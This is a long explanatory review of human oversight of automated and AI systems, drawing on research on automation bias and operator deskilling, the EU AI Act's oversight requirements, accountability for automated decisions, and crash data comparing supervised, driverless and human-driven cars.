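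Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Many supervisors in 1983 had once run their plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time to do this in an emergency.

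Experiments have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer watch effectively for rare events. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect the events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that it is working properly. The person cannot repeat the computer's work in time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". That description fits many predictions, such as which patient will deteriorate overnight, but it is too strong as a general rule. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as it was for people who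 traced a highlighted route through a maze.

### The automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, reached a similar conclusion from later research. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), she restates what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is happening and be able to take over. She attributes this to a loss of situation awareness. Supervisors lose this awareness because displays may leave out information they need, their attention drifts when nothing goes wrong, and watching a task engages the mind less than doing it.

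Her evidence comes largely from aviation. One study she cites found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding and working with the automation. Another review found that two of the biggest factors in automation accidents and incidents were pilots' poor understanding of the automation and the lack of information about what it was doing. These reviews help explain the accidents that happened, but they do not count those that automation prevented, so they cannot show that flying would have been safer with less of it.

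Automation can make people safer even if the conundrum holds. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 8, so 2 get through. A better system makes only 1 error in every 1,000 decisions, but its supervisor has grown inattentive and catches one error in five, so an average of 0.8 get through. The public is safer, although the supervisor now prevents only 0.2 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 8. An employer may reasonably ask whether that is worth a salary. The answer depends partly on how bad the remaining errors are, and Endsley cites research suggesting that automation can make failures in unusual situations more catastrophic.

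### Endsley's five ironies of AI

Endsley argues that AI has all these problems too, along with five ironies of its own. The first is that AI is "still not that intelligent". She wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its database and predict likely words, and that it often made things up. She also wrote that machine learning worked badly in new situations and with noisy sensors. She concluded that AI would not take over whole tasks, so designers had to plan for people to work with it.

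The claim that AI only rephrases stored text no longer holds as stated. It does not explain how GPT-6 Astra solves hard mathematics problems without writing out any working, or how leading models alone wrote better treatment plans than physicians with AI help. AI's reliability is still uneven, which is a reason to check its work, but this does not show that AI will be unable to take over whole tasks.

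Her next irony is that people understand a system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Users predict a machine's behaviour from a mental model, their own picture of how it works. The rules of conventional automation are written down somewhere, but users of a machine-learning system have to build their picture from experience, and they often get it wrong. If the system then learns something new, even a good picture goes out of date. Users still have difficulty forming a good picture, but most current language models do not learn continuously in use. They stay the same until the developer releases a new version, and a hospital can prepare its staff for that version if the supplier announces it.

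Endsley also argues that more capable AI weakens the habits people use to compensate for a machine's faults. People who feel lost normally slow down and look around. But a review of 37 studies found that people judge their own situation awareness badly, so they may not realise they are lost. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency and 15 per cent reported mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley suggests that both reports could be accurate, because drivers who don't have to steer can sometimes look around more and at other times pay less attention. These are self-reports, however, which her argument gives some reason to distrust. Her argument still depends on human psychology and not on the AI of 2023, so progress in AI has not made it obsolete.

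The fourth irony is that people cannot allow for biases they cannot see, and the biases in machine learning are hidden from users and often from developers too. Users also start from the machine's recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree with it, which can compound their own biases. Reviewers of biased hiring advice behaved much like this. But Endsley goes too far in calling AI biases "generally invisible", since auditors have found several by comparing large numbers of decisions.

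Endsley holds that natural language makes it harder to tell how far to trust an answer. People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it, and a fluent paragraph can hide all three. She cites a January 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That figure describes an old system, and many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, which restores one of those cues. But later experiments support her argument about fluency, finding that people tend to believe a model's fluent explanations even when the explanations are wrong.

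### Checking a model that is right three times in four

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people could check a language model when they knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three.

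Participants got 55 per cent right alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have got 75 per cent by always accepting its answers. They showed some discernment, moving towards the model's answer less when it was wrong. But they corrected only 72 of its 192 wrong answers, and in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Judging by the overall score, they also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 right answers.

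A short formula shows how these mistakes combine. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the person corrects, and w the share of right answers that the person wrongly overturns. Checking then changes accuracy by:

c × e − w × (1 − e)

Here e was 0.25, c was 0.375 and w was about 0.18, so accuracy changed by 0.094 − 0.134, a loss of 4 percentage points. If the model were wrong only 1 per cent of the time and people still corrected 37.5 per cent of its errors, checking would improve accuracy only if they overturned fewer than about 1 in 260 of its right answers. The formula gives all errors equal weight. When missing an error could kill someone and a false alarm leads only to a repeat test, checking can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy.

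The researchers also tried two ways to improve checking. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, and they did better than the others when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, but the planned statistical tests found no clear benefit. Their stated confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right. In a second experiment, with GPT-4, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

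Earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment, people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model otherwise. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. Recchia and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI advisers argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

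The participants in the 2025 study were not subject experts, had about seven minutes per question and used models that are now old. A lawyer checking a contract would probably correct more of the AI's errors. But experts can also trust AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. The physicians who used GPT-5.4 in April 2026 often left its good suggestions out of their plans. An employer therefore needs to measure both c and w, because a campaign against over-reliance could raise both without improving the results.

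### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

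Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

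This was not a randomised comparison, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and that the extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. If the doctors' performance did fall, they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare to be very confident of this.

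In Sánchez's review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, this was the only study with direct evidence of deskilling. A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

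| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors seem to have learned nothing lasting from it, because their remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so their group's result is less certain than the experienced doctors' result. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval suggests that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

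Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance while the software was on, and a doctor might carry that habit into an examination without it. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

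A defender of AI can reply that doctors should leave it on, so that lost skill would matter mainly when the software was unavailable or missed something. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Neither study measured how well doctors spot what the software misses, which is the skill a supervisor needs most.

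### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

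- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

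These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

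Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that the model was fallible and still did worse than the model did alone. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated despite a warning about the model. Neither experiment included a comparison group without the warning, so warnings may help a little, but they were not enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual but has little influence over a manager who gives overseers 30 seconds per case.

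Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which is a more demanding standard if regulators enforce it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle this. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but needs an experiment to find out whether a person would press it at the right time.

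### Oversight as permission, and the person who takes the blame

Poor oversight could be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Washington State, for example, lets government agencies use facial recognition for certain high-impact decisions if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green argues that research gives little reason to think people can provide the protection such policies promise. In Green's view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms by creating a false sense of security, and they let agencies and sellers shift responsibility to junior staff.

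The first part of his argument fits the experiments on checking and on biased advice. The second part needs evidence about what governments would have done without these policies, and some might have used the same algorithms with no human review. The second part also applies less well to the AI Act, which imposes other requirements on high-risk systems and assigns human oversight particularly to the risks that remain after developers have met them. A seller could not lawfully offer a human reviewer instead of meeting those other requirements.

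In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the person who ends up with the responsibility to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by leaving the blame with the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the technology.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the operators inferred from an indirect one that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Investigators also found that managers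 had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had cut corners on valve tests.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the public blamed them far out of proportion to their control over the plant, while its designers, managers and regulators received less attention. She finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, and predicted the same for the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver had reportedly been watching her phone, so she was partly to blame, but her job was to watch for rare failures for hours at a time, which Bainbridge had called humanly impossible.

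These few famous accidents do not show how often blame falls this way, but the same thing could easily happen in ordinary work. The nurses who had to respond to every sepsis alert left a record each time they silenced one. If a silenced alert turned out to be right, the record would implicate the nurse rather than the people who chose the threshold.

### What might make oversight work better

Endsley's main remedy is a display that shows what the system detects, how it interprets the situation, what it predicts will happen next and how well it can cope. She cites two large reviews in which this kind of transparency improved people's situation awareness. But she accepts that a display cannot help someone who is attending to something else. Bainbridge had made the same point, and added that operators may learn less about a plant if its display is so clear that they never have to think. She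 also argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer may have to use slower or less efficient methods that they can understand, so effective supervision may make the system less capable.

People can also practise without the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. The National Academies likewise recommended practice with rare and novel events. Simulations can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since everyday work gives them the least practice. But practice may not be enough. Doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was a habit of attention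 rather than a loss of knowledge, they may have needed feedback on what they were missing more than they needed extra unassisted work.

Another approach is to ask for human judgement less often and choose the occasions better. Bainbridge wanted automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, and thought that failures lasting only seconds needed a reliable automatic response. She considered people impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. On that reasoning, a bank would do better to have an employee investigate ten doubtful loan decisions properly than approve 500 a day. But somebody has to identify the doubtful cases, and current agents are poor at recognising their own mistakes, so the bank would also need to check a random sample of the cases that the system classified as easy.

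Planting errors in a system's output can keep reviewers alert and show how many mistakes they catch. Airport security software, for instance, inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and then displays a message that they were a test. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about each test immediately afterwards should reduce this loss of trust.

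Green would shift much of the scrutiny to the period before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to submit a written justification, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could not use the algorithm until the justification had received public review and approval. Endsley similarly wants developers to test the person and the AI together under realistic conditions, and to repeat the tests when the system changes. Such tests could measure how many errors reviewers correct and how many good decisions they spoil, which merely requiring a reviewer does not reveal.

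Institutional review has its own weaknesses. A written justification can become a formality as easily as a reviewer's signature, and repeated testing is slow and expensive. A review board may also forget to compare a flawed algorithm with officials' own flawed decisions. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. If the board rejects every imperfect system, people will still be subject to the existing decisions, which may be worse.

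## When does it work better to take the person out?

An engineer may reasonably question keeping human supervisors if they miss many of a system's errors and overturn some of its good decisions. Defenders of technology-centred design also argue more broadly that researchers have repeatedly underestimated what machines could do without human knowledge, so a design that reserves a permanent place for human judgement may soon be out of date. Driving is the best test of this view because some automated cars need a supervisor, others have none, and there are crash records for both.

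### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods, such as search and learning, eventually outperform systems that have human knowledge of the subject built in. Building in that knowledge helps at first, but then progress slows, while general methods keep improving as computation gets cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if they will only ever have as much computation as they have now, and with a fixed amount, building in what people know is the obvious way to improve a system.

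Sutton concludes that researchers who model a machine on their own idea of human thinking eventually hold it back. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes in pictures.

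This seriously challenges the premise that people can supply what AI lacks. A team might spend years designing a hospital system around a doctor's skill at one step of a diagnosis, only for the next model to do that step better than the doctor.

But Sutton is writing about how to make a machine capable, not about what it should do or who should answer for it. More computation would have made the hospital enrolment software better at predicting costs, but cost was the wrong target. His examples also come from fields where people largely agree on what counts as success, such as winning a chess game or transcribing a recording correctly. He chose prominent successes and did not look for cases where the general method had failed. The winning systems also still contain human ideas. As he notes, modern vision networks use convolution, in which the network applies the same small filter across the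 whole image.

### AI on real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a rough test of the National Academies committee's forecast that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and their score is the share on which evaluators rate the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's.

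The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes the committee's forecast look too confident, but does not refute it, because a freelance project starts after somebody has decided what is needed and a client has asked for it. The committee was thinking of military operations, where working out what is going on may be the hardest part.

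The best agent still fails on nearly six projects in ten, and the score does not show how badly. Rejected work might need ten minutes of correction, or it might be useless. Whether a client should try the agent depends heavily on how much time and money it takes to tell good work from bad.

Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a job, and the client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer only if the AI's work is not good enough. With a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the client saves an average of $206.50 per job in fees, before paying for the AI and for checking its work. If those two cost $70 together, the client still saves an average of $136.50. If a proper check takes an expert half a day and costs $250, the client loses money. At the 2.5 per cent success rate of October 2025, the average saving in fees would have been $12.50, too little to cover the AI and the check in either case.

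Long jobs are harder to hand over than short ones. Margondai and colleagues discuss an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that an agent's chance of success on METR's tests falls exponentially with the length of the task:

S = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time the task would take a person, and T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If T is ten hours, the agent will succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 3.2 hours, but it will reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about nine minutes. An agent that often completes long projects may therefore be safe to leave alone only on very short ones. But if T doubles, so does the length of task the agent can do with 99 per cent reliability. The METR tests mostly involve software, and other work may not follow the same curve.

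### Cars that need a supervisor

Engineers call a car Level 2 if it can steer and control its speed but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, such as a particular city, and needs no human driver. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes (IIHS, 2024). Its president compared them to power windows and heated seats. The main study behind this finding, *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), examined Nissans and BMWs between five and eleven years old.

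Nissan's Level 2 system may not be the reason that cars equipped with it hit the vehicle in front less often. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer of these crashes than cars without crash-avoidance features, and cars that also had the Level 2 system had 62 per cent fewer. But the system's apparent benefit was as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for it, as on fast ones. The cars with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

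*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

| Equipment | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
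| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, with injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Lane warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 3.1–7.4% |
| The same, plus lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 1.3–7.4% |

Lane keeping steers a drifting car back, while lane centring steers all the time and is one of the main parts of a Level 2 system. Adding lane centring made no clear difference to the total number of crashes. The package with lane centring was the only one with a statistically significant reduction in fatal and serious crashes. The reduction was 12 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 21.2 per cent and overlaps with those of the simpler packages.

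With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine watches for a lapse. With a Level 2 system, the machine drives and the person has to watch it, which gets boring. This may explain part of the difference in results, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Most drivers leave emergency braking on all the time and use Level 2 systems only occasionally, and neither study's data showed whether a system was on when the car crashed.

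Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that US investigators found over-reliance on driver-assistance systems had contributed to two fatal crashes of cars with BlueCruise, and that they want better monitoring of drivers. Letting drivers share the steering may also help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that people used to systems that share the steering are more willing to put their hands on the wheel in a difficult situation than people used to systems that switch off when the driver tries to steer. This supports human-centred design, though greater willingness to steer does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

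### Cars with no driver

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is difficult because companies have had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes of Level 4 cars on American public roads between July 2021 and December 2024. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

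Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so rates could be calculated for Waymo alone. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver. The baseline was 222 billion miles driven by people in the same urban areas and years. Both figures exclude motorways. A rate ratio of 0.32 in the table means Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate.

| Crashes | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
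|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Running into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall result is too large to be due to chance, but three crashes with cyclists are too few to draw a conclusion from. Results also differed between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where it had driven little, the rates were about equal.

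Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, where it would have expected 65 with human drivers.

Waymo's percentages depend partly on assuming a higher crash rate for human drivers. For San Francisco it assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and adjusts for its taxis spending more time on streets with higher crash rates. Both adjustments are defensible, but they make a big difference. As a rough check, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still about 55 per cent lower than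 Teoh and colleagues' human rate of 1.49, although the periods and cities do not match exactly.

Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because the cars are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes at several companies with a national sample of human ones. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap. An empty car puts fewer people at risk, but if taxis add many empty journeys, the extra traffic could cancel the benefit.

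It is too early to say whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. They had none in 50 million miles, which is encouraging, but human drivers were involved in only about one every 45 million miles, on Teoh and colleagues' figures. A fleet with the same rate would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time.

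Jang also found that driverless cars seldom run into the vehicle in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they did so about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, this ratio would make them look safer than they are, but Jang found no sign of such an effect in the data.

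None of these studies compares the same car with and without a supervisor. Of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes, 25 happened with a supervisor, but Waymo does not publish its supervised mileage, so its crash rate with a supervisor is unknown. Level 2 cars are a poor substitute for supervised Waymo cars because they have different sensors and use different roads. The evidence therefore shows that a driverless service can crash less often than human drivers do, but not that removing the supervisor made the cars safer.

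### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two crashes shaped public opinion more than any statistics did, and each ended a company's programme. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber's safety plan relied on a supervisor in the driving seat to catch what the software missed, but the supervisor was looking away. The crash is therefore evidence against supervised automation as much as against the software.

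In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but an alert driver would probably have got out to look first. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxi business in December 2024.

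An advocate of human oversight can fairly cite Cruise as a case where a person would have helped. A policy also has to consider the crashes that people cause, which rarely make the news. But the statistics in favour of driverless cars are mainly about Waymo's cars. Cruise never published the mileage needed to calculate a comparable crash rate, and Teoh and colleagues judged its driverless cars somewhat more likely than Waymo's to have been the main cause of a crash.

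### What the successes have in common

For some years after 1997, a chess player working with a program could beat that program playing alone. Programs then improved until the person seldom had anything useful to add.

In mathematics, software can now take over the judging as well. A proof checker such as Lean tests each step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of logic. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that AI had helped settle a long-open conjecture about quantum computing that bears his name, and that Lean had certified the proof. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a correct proof of a mistranslated problem would also pass. Margondai and colleagues note that experts translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language before Google DeepMind's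 systems reached silver-medal standard on them.

The successful cases largely share four conditions: a bounded task, a clear measure of success, plentiful feedback, and either results that are easy to check or a safe fallback. A hospital treatment plan is included for contrast.

| Task | Boundaries | Measure of success | Feedback | Checking or fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fixed rules | Win, draw or loss | Unlimited practice games | A lost game hurts nobody |
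| Formal proof | One stated theorem | The proof passes or fails | After every attempt | Software checks it |
| City taxi | Chosen streets, mostly good weather | Crashes and injuries per mile | Millions of miles | The car can usually stop |
| Treatment plan | Patients may have several illnesses at once | Health, perhaps months later | Slow and incomplete | Checking takes an expert |

The boundaries of a task matter a great deal for robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives their success rate as 89.4 per cent on a simulated test of handling objects, but only 12 per cent on real household tasks. A real kitchen changes from day to day in ways that a simulation doesn't have to, though the two figures come from different tests and the data run only to early 2026.

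Driving meets the last condition least reliably. A taxi on a city street can usually stop when its software is unsure, unlike an aircraft in flight, but the Cruise taxi's fallback made the injury worse.

AI can also do well where these conditions are missing. Leading models wrote better treatment plans than physicians who had AI help, although feedback in medicine is slow and there is no easy way to check a plan. The conditions matter more for detecting a system's errors than for how well it performs. A taxi company learns of a crash the same day, but a hospital may never learn that a different drug would have worked better. Where errors stay hidden, removing the person removes one of the few chances to catch them, even if that person would catch only a few.

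### The people around a driverless car

Advocates of human-centred design can reply that a driverless taxi still depends on people. Waymo employs remote assistants, and Stanford HAI says off-site staff can take over driverless cars when necessary. Giving a car advice is different from driving it remotely, but Teoh and colleagues point out that federal crash records do not distinguish between the two. Companies also choose where the cars go, and so far most of those places have good weather. Waymo's low crash rate therefore reflects its staff and its choice of locations as well as its software.

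A driverless car still has to be designed around its passengers and other road users. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) reviewed 1,493 crashes for the US road safety regulator. In several of the typical cases, the car had stopped correctly, so better steering would not have helped. One passenger opened a rear door into the path of an SUV while getting out, and another did the same while getting in. About a quarter of the sideswipes in which another vehicle hit a car with no safety driver happened during a passenger pick-up. A human taxi driver might have warned the passenger or chosen a better place to stop. A driverless car needs a substitute, such as a warning about approaching traffic or a door that stays locked until the traffic has passed.

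Somebody must also decide whether the service is safe enough and notice if it gets worse. The president of IIHS says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. The researchers had to read hundreds of reports by hand, and most companies do not disclose their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage figures for each location, which would let the public judge companies other than Waymo.

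Advocates who make this reply are right that removing the driver does not mean ignoring people. They also concede a lot, because they cannot then cite the need for remote staff and careful door design as a reason to keep a driver.

Remote assistance avoids one of the supervisor's main difficulties, because an assistant who responds to a car's request does not have to watch an uneventful road for hours. But the car has to detect that it needs help. The Cruise taxi misclassified the collision and began to pull over before anyone at the company could intervene.

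## Would the human-centred case survive if the failings were fixed?

Some reasons for human-centred design do not depend on AI's failings. They concern who answers for a decision, whether people can shape decisions about themselves, what people understand, and who gets the income and power. These reasons would still apply in a hospital whose AI system for choosing treatments worked as well on unfamiliar patients as on familiar ones, treated groups fairly by a measure everyone accepted, and showed exactly how it reached each answer. No such system exists, but the question of what role people would still have is worth asking because leading models alone already write better treatment plans than physicians with AI help.

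### Accountability and autonomy

Some patients would die even with the ideal system, because treatments sometimes fail by chance. A patient's family may then want somebody to justify the decision, pay compensation if it was wrong, and change what the hospital does next. The system could explain its answer, but it could not pay damages or lose a licence.

Accountability does not require a person to approve each decision. An airbag inflates without anyone's approval, and people can still sue its manufacturer. The hospital or the developer has more money, and more control over the system, than a doctor with 30 seconds to approve its output. Adding that doctor may weaken accountability if the blame then falls on someone who had little control. Accountability is therefore a poor reason to add a supervisor, though it remains a good reason to name an organisation that must answer for the system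 and an official who can change or withdraw it.

Autonomy matters most when the right decision depends on what somebody values. A patient with cancer may have to choose between a treatment that would probably add a year to her life and one that would leave her well enough to travel. Predicting her choice is not the same as letting her make it, even if a good system could predict it better than a busy doctor would, as a defender of automation might argue. Similarly, a voter would have a complaint if officials filled in her ballot for her, even if they picked her favourite candidate.

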